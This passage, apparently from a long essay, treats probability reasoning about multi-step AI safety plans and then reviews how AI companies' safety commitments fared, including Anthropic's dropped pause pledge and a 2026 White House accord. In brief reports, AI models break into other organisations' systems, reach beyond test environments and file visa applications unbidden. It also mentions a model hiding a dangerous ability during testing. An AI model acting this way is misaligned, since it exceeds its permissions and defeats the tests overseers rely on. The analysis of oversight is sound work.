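with each condition estimated on the supposition that the earlier ones held. If the conditions are independent, meaning that one holding doesn't make another more or less likely, the judge can simply multiply their separate probabilities. Eight independent conditions with a 0.9 chance each, the number Dickens found in Google DeepMind's plan, all hold with probability 0.9⁸, or 0.43. At 0.8 each the result is 0.17. Most people would describe something with an 80 percent chance as likely, and a plan that needs eight such things will probably fail.

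Allowing a second attempt at each step can make a plan much more likely to succeed. Suppose a step has a 0.8 chance of success, and people can retry it once with the same chance if it fails. The step then fails only if both attempts fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2², or 0.96. Eight such steps all succeed with probability 0.72.

A disjunctive plan works if any one of several routes succeeds. If three independent routes each have a 0.3 chance of success, the probability that all three fail is 0.7³, or about 0.34, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.66.

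The conditions in a plan are rarely independent, though. Suppose the eight conditions at 0.8 all depend on how competent the government is. There is an even chance that it is competent, in which case each condition holds with probability 0.95, and otherwise each holds with probability 0.65. Each still has a 0.8 chance on average, but all eight now hold with probability 0.35, about twice the figure for independent conditions. The figure is higher because if one condition holds, the government is more likely to be competent, and so the others are more likely to hold too.

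Dependence makes second attempts and alternative routes less useful, however. A company that fails to secure its computers may fail because it lacks the skill, and it will still lack it next month. If a second attempt works only 40 percent of the time, each step has a 0.88 chance of success and all eight have a 0.36 chance. Similarly, three routes may all require that governments take the danger seriously. If there's an even chance that they do, and each route then has a 0.6 chance, each route has a 0.3 chance overall. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.47, compared with 0.66 if the routes were independent.

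| Plan | Independent | Dependent, as in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Eight conditions at 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| The same, with one more attempt at each | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Three routes at 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Conditions can also work against each other. Fear might make a government act quickly but also make it secretive, which is bad for a plan that needs both speed and openness. In the worst case, the eight conditions, each with a 90 percent chance of holding, never fail together. Their 10 percent chances of failure then add up to 80 percent, and the plan has a 20 percent chance. In the best case, they always fail together and the plan has a 90 percent chance. If we know only the chance of each condition, the plan's chance could be anywhere from 20 to 90 percent. The author's explanation of what the conditions have in common may therefore matter more than a more precise estimate for each one.

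### What finding a plan shows

Suppose a judge gives a 0.3 credence to the claim that some goal, such as a treaty that both sides can enforce, is attainable. A capable group then spends a year looking for a concrete plan. If the goal is attainable, the group has a 0.6 chance of finding a plan that survives expert criticism. If it is not, the group still has a 0.1 chance of producing one that looks sound and isn't. By Bayes's rule, the judge's credence after the group finds a plan should be

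(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

If the group finds nothing, it should be

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.75 = 0.16

Now suppose that two people spent an afternoon on the question. They would find a plan with probability 0.1 if the goal is attainable and 0.05 if it isn't. When they find nothing, the credence falls only from 0.3 to 0.29:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.27 / 0.935 = 0.29

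So "nobody has a concrete plan" is a strong objection only if people have looked hard for one. If ten pairs of people, thinking independently, each spent an afternoon like that and found no concrete plan, the credence would fall to 0.20. But ten pairs who had read the same three essays would probably miss the same plans, so their failures would be weaker evidence.

The 0.1 chance of a convincing but unsound plan is just as important. Suppose the group writes so well, or its critics are so lenient, that it would produce a convincing plan half the time even for an unattainable goal. Then a finished plan raises the credence only from 0.3 to 0.34. Detail is evidence because unsound plans usually fail when somebody tries to fill it in. An inspection method that hostile engineers have tried and failed to cheat changes the odds a lot, while a budget for an agency's staff barely changes them because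 it is easy to write whether or not the agency could do its job.

Nobody can expect in advance that the search will raise their credence on average. The serious search has a 25 percent chance of finding a plan, which would raise credence to 0.72, and a 75 percent chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 0.16. The average is 0.25 × 0.72 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.30, the same as before the search. Someone who becomes more confident when a group produces a plan must therefore become less confident when the group fails to find one.

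### Seventy agreements in Oakland

The best-known warning about plans with many steps comes from Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973). In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, set aside about $23 million for public works in Oakland, California, hoping to create some 3,000 jobs. Under the plan, the agency would pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and a company that leased the hangar would expand and hire minority workers. O'Toole (2011) recounts in *The EDA in Oakland* that the money was available, local people seemed supportive and there was little apparent conflict, but after several years almost nothing had happened.

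Pressman and Wildavsky wrote that the causes "were of a prosaic and everyday character", and they blamed no one in particular. Many people had to approve things and then stick to what they had approved. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 points that required a decision and 70 separate agreements in all, then calculated how likely the programme was to get through all 70 if the agreements were independent. The figures below are recalculated.

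| Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 | Number of agreements that brings the chance below half |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 1 in 6 million | 4 |
| 90% | 0.06% | 7 |
| 95% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 99% | 49% | 69 |

The book's table lists about 0.4 percent in the 95 percent row, which seems to be a mistake, but the correct figure is still low. Even if each participant is 99 percent likely to agree, the programme is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

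Most programmes can't work this way, because governments do build hangars. Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 with more probability theory and a considerably more optimistic conclusion. One of Bowen's points was that officials keep asking, and a person who refuses in March may agree in June. If officials can ask three times for each agreement, with an 80 percent chance each time, they have a 99.2 percent chance of getting each one and a 57 percent chance of getting all 70, compared with one in six million if they can ask only once.

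Bowen also pointed out that officials can bundle agreements. If they put the 70 questions into ten packages, each with an 80 percent chance, the programme has an 11 percent chance of success with one attempt per package and 66 percent if each package can have a second. They can also scale back the policy so that it needs fewer agreements. At 95 percent each, 20 agreements have a 36 percent chance of all being reached, compared with 2.8 percent for 70.

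Momentum may raise the probability even more, because people like to join something that is succeeding, so each agreement can make the next one easier to get. Suppose the first person has a 20 percent chance of refusing, and each agreement halves the chance that the next person refuses. The chances of agreement are then 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 and so on, and the programme has about a 65 percent chance of getting every agreement it needs, whether it needs 10 or 70. An official who expected momentum like this would start with the people most likely to agree and approach the difficult ones later.

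In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) re-examined the whole model. He concluded that its apparent proof depends on its assumptions and calculations, that the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fits only one special case of how governments carry out policies. He also suggested that success may require organisations to depend on each other, which the model treats as the problem. O'Toole adds that Pressman and Wildavsky told a gripping story and fitted the theory to it afterwards. They also chose a programme that had gone wrong, and a single failure can show how a plan that needs many agreements fails but not how often such plans fail.

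When judging an AI safety strategy, the number of agreements is less informative than what happens after a refusal. A legislature that rejects a licensing bill can vote on it again the next year, but a company whose dangerous model has reached a thief's computer can't get it back by trying again. Bowen's optimism therefore suits the political steps of a plan much better than the steps where one failure is irreversible. A deadline can make a political step irreversible too, since a treaty that takes five years of repeated requests is not much use if the danger arrives in three.

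### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to the "endgame" at the convention, and gave Trump at best an even chance at each. The probability of passing all six at even odds is about 1.6 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's method would have given him a 25 percent chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put his chance at about 74 percent.

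Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and thinks people usually make three mistakes. They estimate each stage's probability from what they believe now, instead of assuming that all the earlier stages succeeded. They overlook other ways to reach a stage, so they treat optional steps as necessary. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing more stages.

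The Alignment Forum's wiki entry on the *multiple stage fallacy* grants that a low estimate of Trump's chances in 2015 may still have been reasonable. It argues that Silver's more probable mistake was to think that if Trump did pass four stages, each of the remaining two would still be an even chance.

A small model with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose there's a 10 percent chance that a candidate is much stronger than the experts believe, in which case he passes each stage with probability 0.9. Otherwise he is weak and passes each with probability 0.4. His chance of passing the first stage is then 0.45, and using that figure for all six stages gives a 0.8 percent chance of passing them all. The correct answer is 0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.4⁶, or 5.7 percent, which is about seven times as high but still low enough that the experts were right to expect a defeat. But if he passes four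 stages, the chance that he is strong rises from 10 to 74 percent, and his chance of passing the other two is 64 percent.

Yudkowsky says people find it hard to update far enough on a surprising event they are only imagining. The same problem arises with a treaty. A sceptic may give a 10 percent chance that China signs, and then a 10 percent chance that it admits inspectors. The sceptic may have pictured today's China for both estimates, but a China that had signed would probably have leaders who had come to fear losing control of AI, and they might well admit inspectors.

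Reluctance to use extreme probabilities causes an error that grows with the number of conditions. If eight conditions each have a 0.97 chance and a cautious reader assigns 0.9 to each, the reader gets 43 percent instead of the correct 78 percent. If the author then splits every condition in two, the plan is no less likely to work, but a reader who still assigns 0.9 to each gets 19 percent. A judge can check for this by merging neighbouring conditions and estimating them again. If the total changes a lot, much of it came from how the plan was divided.

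Yudkowsky's most extreme example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them) would work, which Kaufman had broken down into many separate ways it could fail. Kaufman replied that each probability already assumed nothing had gone wrong earlier. He had considered only one route because he thought it was far more likely than the others, and he objected to the suggestion that he wanted cryonics to fail. His March 2016 post, *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, described Yudkowsky's warning as being about "a way to screw up predictive modeling".

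Kaufman's numbers implied about a 3 percent chance that a company would freeze a customer well and keep the body frozen. One commenter took these numbers seriously but argued that if this did happen, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful business, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for reviving people. To calculate the overall probability properly, Kaufman would have had to allow for explanations like this in some thirty separate estimates.

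Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way is too strong. Another reader had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and recalled that its best forecasters multiplied stages all the time. The formula for multiplying conditional probabilities is correct. If a plan needs eight things to happen, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the plan has a 17 percent chance of success, however well its author explains it. The author can reasonably dispute whether the plan needs all eight, and whether the judge estimated the later ones on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened.

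### More than one route

Dickens prefers what he calls breadth-first plans. In his sketch, people take three actions that each rest on a different condition, so one action can still work if the conditions for the others turn out to be false. If each condition independently has a 70 percent chance of being true, a plan that needs all three has a 34 percent chance, compared with 97 percent for a plan that needs any one of them.

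Dickens wants the same breadth inside each part of a plan, as in Google DeepMind's two lines of defence, training and containment. He thinks the broadest divisions matter most because they cover the most likely futures. He also thinks that adding branches to branches soon becomes complicated without much benefit.

Pursuing several routes takes more money and attention than pursuing one. Suppose a funder could put everything into one route and give it a 50 percent chance, or divide the money among three independent routes. Dividing it makes at least one success more likely as long as each route still has more than a 21 percent chance. Research routes probably would, because three small teams can often do nearly as well as one large one. A treaty might not, because a government that spends only a third of its diplomatic effort on it may get nothing.

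Routes that look separate may also fail for the same reason. If an audit, a licence and an insurance requirement all rely on the same break-in test, a dangerous model that conceals its ability during the test gets past all three. A judge can list a few possible failures, such as the tests missing a dangerous model or the government losing interest, and for each one cross out every route it would block.

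The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake. Someone who wants an event to seem likely can list many routes to it and slightly overestimate each. Ten independent routes with a 2 percent chance each give an 18 percent chance overall. Assigning each route 10 percent instead, because that sounds modest, gives 65 percent, and simply adding the ten estimates gives 100 percent. The post's author rarely sees people do this calculation explicitly. More often, they just say that the case for an event is disjunctive, which hides the overestimate.

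### How detail distorts judgement

People tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will, even when they know the probability of each. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people bets on coloured marbles. The first bet required drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. The second required drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time, which has a 48 percent chance. The third required at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10 percent red, which has a 52 percent chance. Most people preferred the second bet to the first, and the first to the third, which is the reverse of the correct order. They seem to have started from the 90 or the 10 percent and not adjusted far enough.

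A forecast can seem more likely when its details form a story, even though adding details cannot make it more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) named the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The typical estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, and the group that read about it gave an estimate more than three times as high.

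No analyst saw both versions. People usually judge plans the same way, reading the detailed version without ever estimating the probability of the bare one. In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman found that participants made the error much less often when asked how many of 100 people fit each description than when asked what percentage did. Someone judging a plan can use the same method by imagining 100 attempts at it and estimating how many get past each step.

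Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and they then thought the victory they had imagined was more likely. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic. To counter it, AI Futures Project suggests that scenario writers produce several scenarios with different starting conditions and turning points, and prefer policies that would work across them.

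Listing the ways something can happen has a similar effect. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) had 120 Stanford students estimate how people in the United States die. Students who considered natural causes as a whole put them at 58 percent of deaths. Students who estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave figures that added up to 73 percent. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32 to 53 percent when students estimated accidents, homicides and the rest separately. Tversky and Koehler called this unpacking. An author who lists five ways for a treaty to succeed will probably make success seem likelier than one who writes "the treaty succeeds", and a critic can make failure seem likelier by listing five ways for it to fail.

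Unpacking an event into examples doesn't always raise its estimated probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that listing typical examples made little difference, and that listing unusual ones lowered the estimate. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" was less likely than death from disease, although the two are the same. The unusual examples seem to have drawn their attention away from cancer and heart disease. So an author who describes only an exotic danger, such as an AI that builds a new kind of virus, may make readers less worried about AI.

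Readers also overlook what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8 percent of failures to "all other problems". People who saw a version with several large branches missing should have assigned about 47 percent to that category, but assigned only 14 percent. Someone who reads a plan with a table of risks will probably also leave too little room for the risks that its author never thought of.

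Concrete wording might also matter apart from what it describes. Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke (2010) found that people judged trivia more likely to be true when it was worded concretely. A concrete statement might be that one can count more bridges in Hamburg than in any other European city, and the abstract version that Hamburg holds the European record for bridges. The evidence for this effect is now weak. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019) repeated the experiment with 246 people in person and 220 online, and found differences of only 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, neither distinguishable from zero. Someone judging a plan should worry much more about a good story or an incomplete list than about concrete wording.

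### Correcting an estimate

Someone who has read a detailed plan and estimated its probability of success can correct that estimate in six steps. The example uses the test-and-pause plan with invented figures. The plan's goal is to keep thieves from stealing a model that can break into networks.

1. Decide which probability to estimate. Here it is the chance of reaching the goal if a government attempts the plan.

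2. Cross out every detail that the goal doesn't need, and merge steps that would succeed or fail together. In the example, four remain.

3. Imagine 100 attempts and follow them through the steps in order. Companies test honestly in 80 of them. Among those 80, the test detects the dangerous ability in time in 56, the company halts in about 50, and its improved security keeps thieves out in 40.

4. Put back second attempts and other routes, allowing for what they share. If a government inspector repeats the tests and catches half of what the company missed, the plan succeeds in about 49 attempts.

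5. Leave room for failures that nobody listed. If these ruin one in five of the remaining attempts, 39 are left.

6. Make a second estimate without looking at the steps, from how often roughly similar rules have worked elsewhere. If it is very different, look for the step that explains the difference, and average the two if no step does. With an outside estimate of 20 percent, the average is about 30 percent.

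That is enough for the version of the law that expires after three years, which breaks even at a credence of 17 percent, but not quite enough for the permanent version, which breaks even at 33 percent.

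## How AI companies' safety commitments have fared

Anyone estimating how often a rule works needs a record of similar rules. AI companies have been making safety promises since at least 2023, and the outcomes of a few are now known. These are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the best-known cases may have drawn attention because something went wrong. But they show which parts of a promise companies kept, and whether the precise parts lasted longer than the vague ones.

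### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI far smarter than people. The company promised the team computing power: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. That month, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never allocated the promised computing power to the team, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work.

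On the five-level scale, the pledge is a named action with an amount and a period attached. The amount was less definite than it looked, because the 20 percent applied to the computing power OpenAI had when it made the promise. If OpenAI had 100 units then and doubled its total every year, it would have promised 20 units and would have 800 by the fourth year. It could then keep its promise with 2.5 percent of its computing power, while anyone who remembered only "20 percent" would expect 160 units. The promise also had no schedule, so OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years and still claimed that it would catch up in the fourth.

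The number made the shortfall easier to notice. If OpenAI had promised "substantial resources", it could have called whatever the team got substantial. But the number gave nobody at OpenAI a reason to hand over chips that the company could use for its products. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan has the same gap, since it leaves open who would reserve computing power for safety and why.

A more concrete promise might have specified how many chip-hours the team would get each quarter, and required the head of the team to publish how many it received and the board to explain any shortfall. OpenAI could still have broken that promise, but outsiders would have known within three months, without waiting for employees to talk to a reporter.

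### Anthropic's if-then commitments

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early frontier safety framework. Its core was a set of if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated safety measure if an AI model shows a stated capability. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, the company would need stronger protections against misuse and theft. Such promises are attractive because people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does.

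Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but had intentionally left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress outruns the safety procedures. The commitment was only as clear as the levels it depended on, so a reader in 2023 could work out roughly what would oblige Anthropic to stop before ASL-3, but not before ASL-4.

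Anthropic also had a theory of change, which it later described as having four parts. First, the policy would make its staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. This was the only part within Anthropic's control. Second, other companies would adopt similar policies, in what Anthropic calls a race to the top. Third, when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade companies and governments to act. Fourth, governments would be ready to help by the time models needed protections that no company could provide alone.

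The company then revised the policy several times. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the changes below, among others.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A general duty to show that models are well short of the thresholds replaced tests chosen in advance | The most accurate tests change too often |
| October 2024 | Full assessments could come after six months of improvements instead of three | The shorter cycle left too little time to improve the tests |
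| October 2024 | A certain level of autonomous ability would lead to further study instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards | That level did not call for ASL-3 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below | Thresholds do not fall into neat groups |
| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger |

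Some of these changes look sensible, because a precise number isn't useful without a basis. The 2023 version had a rule about using 1 percent of compute to draw out a model's abilities in testing, and a sixfold safety margin below the thresholds. Anthropic removed both and said that the science of testing was too immature to determine exactly how large a margin should be.

The March 2025 change is harder to defend. Leaving ASL-4 undefined was reasonable in 2023 partly because Anthropic had promised to define the tests for it before they mattered. Once Anthropic withdrew that promise, it no longer had a deadline for defining them. It narrowed the ASL-3 standard in May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into operation. Its reason was at least specific enough to argue with. It thought the danger came mostly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which theft by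 an employee would hardly affect.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, complain that some companies weaken their commitments without logging or justifying the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or retreating from them. Anthropic kept a log and gave reasons, so its critics could see each change. They could not have done so if the 2023 policy had been a page of general principles.

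### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are now mostly in the second group, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Firstpost reported that Anthropic had confirmed it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" and had blamed heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation.

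Anthropic argues at greater length in the policy that the combined danger from all AI developers is what matters to society. It says that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The company withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

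Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them have concluded that such promises from AI companies are worthless, and ask why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic would presumably reply that it had always called the policy a living document. That is true, and its board may amend the policy after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. But other people can't rely much on a promise that the company can cancel before it becomes burdensome, whether or not cancelling it counts as a breach.

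In an unusually frank review of its own theory of change, Anthropic reported that the policy had pushed its staff to build better safeguards, including programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and California, New York and the European Union began to require companies to publish such frameworks. But Anthropic also acknowledged that the thresholds had produced little agreement about the danger and that the US federal government had done little.

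The thresholds were partly too vague. Anthropic could not tell whether some models had crossed a threshold or had only come close. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. It supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before they finish. The threshold for AI research in the new version may cause similar trouble. It applies when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Although this wording is precise, experts could easily disagree about whether a given model qualifies.

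However, vagueness doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. When the company was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway and so stayed within its policy. The uncertainty did make it harder to persuade other people.

Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and would rather specify what a developer has to argue and which attackers the argument should cover. This is a reasonable objection to the old testing rules, but a company can replace its list of controls and still promise to pause when it has no good argument that a model is safe. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes the new kind of argument but drops the unconditional promise to pause.

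The difficulty of the safeguards explains more. Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards in place by itself at a reasonable cost, but those for higher levels might be impossible for one company. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes the strongest level of protection against theft by governments as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It could therefore have written precise definitions, but honest ones would have committed it to safeguards it might be unable to put in place alone.

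Nobody outside Anthropic could make it pause. Unlike a company under the test-and-pause plan, it faced no fine for continuing, and no law required its rivals to pause too. Its record isn't enough to fully separate the effect of a commitment's wording from the effect of how burdensome it was, because ASL-3 was both the most detailed of the stricter levels and the least burdensome. Better evidence would come from a company that had made a vague promise that was easy to keep or a detailed one that was hard to keep.

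### What remains of the promise to delay

Version 3.0 still contains two promises to delay, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that kind of argument, Anthropic promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

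Neither promise would apply if a single careless competitor were just behind Anthropic, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and not every competitor would be careful. Yet many people would most want somebody to slow down in such a situation. If three rivals are close to the frontier and each independently has a 70 percent chance of taking strong precautions, the chance that all three do is only 34 percent. With five rivals, it is 17 percent. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is clear enough, and warns that it will often lack the information to be sure.

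The promises about procedure are firmer. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a report covers highly capable models and omits important information, at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company must see a nearly complete copy, and Anthropic will ask for public comments within 30 days. A third party checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. Anyone can notice a missing report, but Anthropic could publish every report on time and still build a model it considers dangerous, as long as it explains why it went ahead.

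Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets further goals, which are public but not binding. Anthropic says it will openly grade its progress and try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. The goals range from keeping central records of all critical AI development, which an auditor could check, to starting "moonshot" projects in information security, which the company could do on a very small budget. By 26 May 2026, Anthropic had issued three more versions after version 3.0.

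### Scores for company frameworks

Anthropic's safety framework scored highest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed in December 2025, two months before version 3.0. The team, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement with every score.

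In their ideal, which is close to an if-then commitment, a company states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then picks a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard of protection that it must meet if the sign appears. If it can't meet that standard, it pauses.

Anthropic's safety framework scored 34 percent, Cohere's scored 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, a "peer ceiling" three times the median.

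| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: setting limits on risk | 17% | 39% |

The table can help readers decide where to ask for more detail. Companies have little excuse for vagueness about governance, because banks and airlines settled long ago how to appoint a risk officer and give auditors access. Yet the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. Setting limits on risk is harder, and companies pressed for an exact figure may invent one. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to anything measurable.

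Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies qualify important decisions, including whether to pause, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". This is vague in the strict sense, because no one could show that a company had failed to consider a pause. Several companies judge their own risk by comparison with competitors. Two companies could each reason that their model adds little danger because the other's is already available, and both could then lower their standards without breaking their frameworks. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also allows arguments of this kind, although the board and the trust must approve a report that relies heavily on one.

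The scores measure companies' written commitments, not their safety. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these commitments may not reflect what companies do, that the scoring involves subjective judgement, and that they measured whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could score well by promising a great deal and then ignoring it, while one that protects its models very well might score poorly because it wrote almost nothing down. Anthropic's score of 34 percent did not indicate that, within three months, the company would withdraw its promise to pause.

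The scores are better evidence about whether outsiders can hold a company to its commitments. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders mostly can't at present, and they think the frameworks may work better as tools for companies to improve their own risk management. This fits Anthropic's account of its own policy, which worked best in its effect on the company's engineers.

California has tried to enforce these commitments through SB-53, which requires large developers to publish their frameworks and lets the state fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Unless the law specifies what companies must promise, it may encourage them to make vaguer promises, since they can be fined only for breaking their own. A $1 million fine is also small compared with the cost of a long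 delay, which was $200 million in the earlier hypothetical example.

### A plan that people carried out

The companies' promises were part of a larger plan that many people in AI safety shared. In April 2026, one participant described from memory the plan as of mid-2024. People would first gain time, mainly by getting companies to promise to stop if their models became dangerous. They would then build AI powerful enough to double or triple the speed of research, and align or control it well enough to use it. Finally, they would use its help to develop technical and political solutions.

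This is a chain of steps, and the participant could also state its main assumptions. One was that nobody could halt AI development soon, but there might be enough political will for conditional promises. Another was that people could not solve alignment unaided in the time available, but fairly weak AI systems could do a lot of useful work. Connell and Kubisch found that planners struggle most with the middle of a chain, but here the last step had the least support, and many people hoped to improvise it.

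By this account, people did most of what the plan required, but its first step largely failed. They put money and talent into Anthropic, into tests for dangerous abilities, and into methods for aligning and controlling existing models. Other companies' frameworks were less strict than Anthropic's, and many had no provision for withdrawing a model. Anthropic then loosened its own framework. AI also improved quickly, which reduced how much time the plan could gain. The more ambitious lines of technical research had mostly not succeeded, and the American administration was hostile to the idea of AI safety.

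The participant still did not think the cause was lost. Practical alignment methods had worked somewhat better than expected, and governments outside the United States seemed to have more influence than before. Buying time may therefore have been less critical than the plan implied, since the later steps could still go well without it. This is one person's quickly written view, and another person in the field replied that this had been one circle's plan while others pursued alternatives.

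The plan was concrete enough for people to follow and for one of them to find the assumption that had failed. But it included no criteria for deciding that it had failed. Its supporters could have agreed in 2024 that if no second company had made a firm promise to pause by the end of 2025, they would stop relying on such promises and put more effort into laws. Without a deadline like that, they could treat each weak framework as a first draft.

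### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord covers existing models.

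Each company promised four layers of checks: "robust" internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the companies as saying that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that there are no new legal requirements for now, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

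The easiest promise in the accord to test is that the companies will stop their models from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways". Mascellino reports that Anthropic had already disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Another such incident would break the promise, regardless of how "robust" is defined.

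The administration's AI task force began work in October. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first action was prompted by an incident in which an Anthropic model being tested submitted visa applications. That month, the task force told AI companies to report such incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed on some. By then SpaceX had replaced xAI on the list of companies. The first two columns below come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

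| Deadline | What each company has to do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether it names a team, though it could rename an old one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company publishes it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
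| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless it publishes them |
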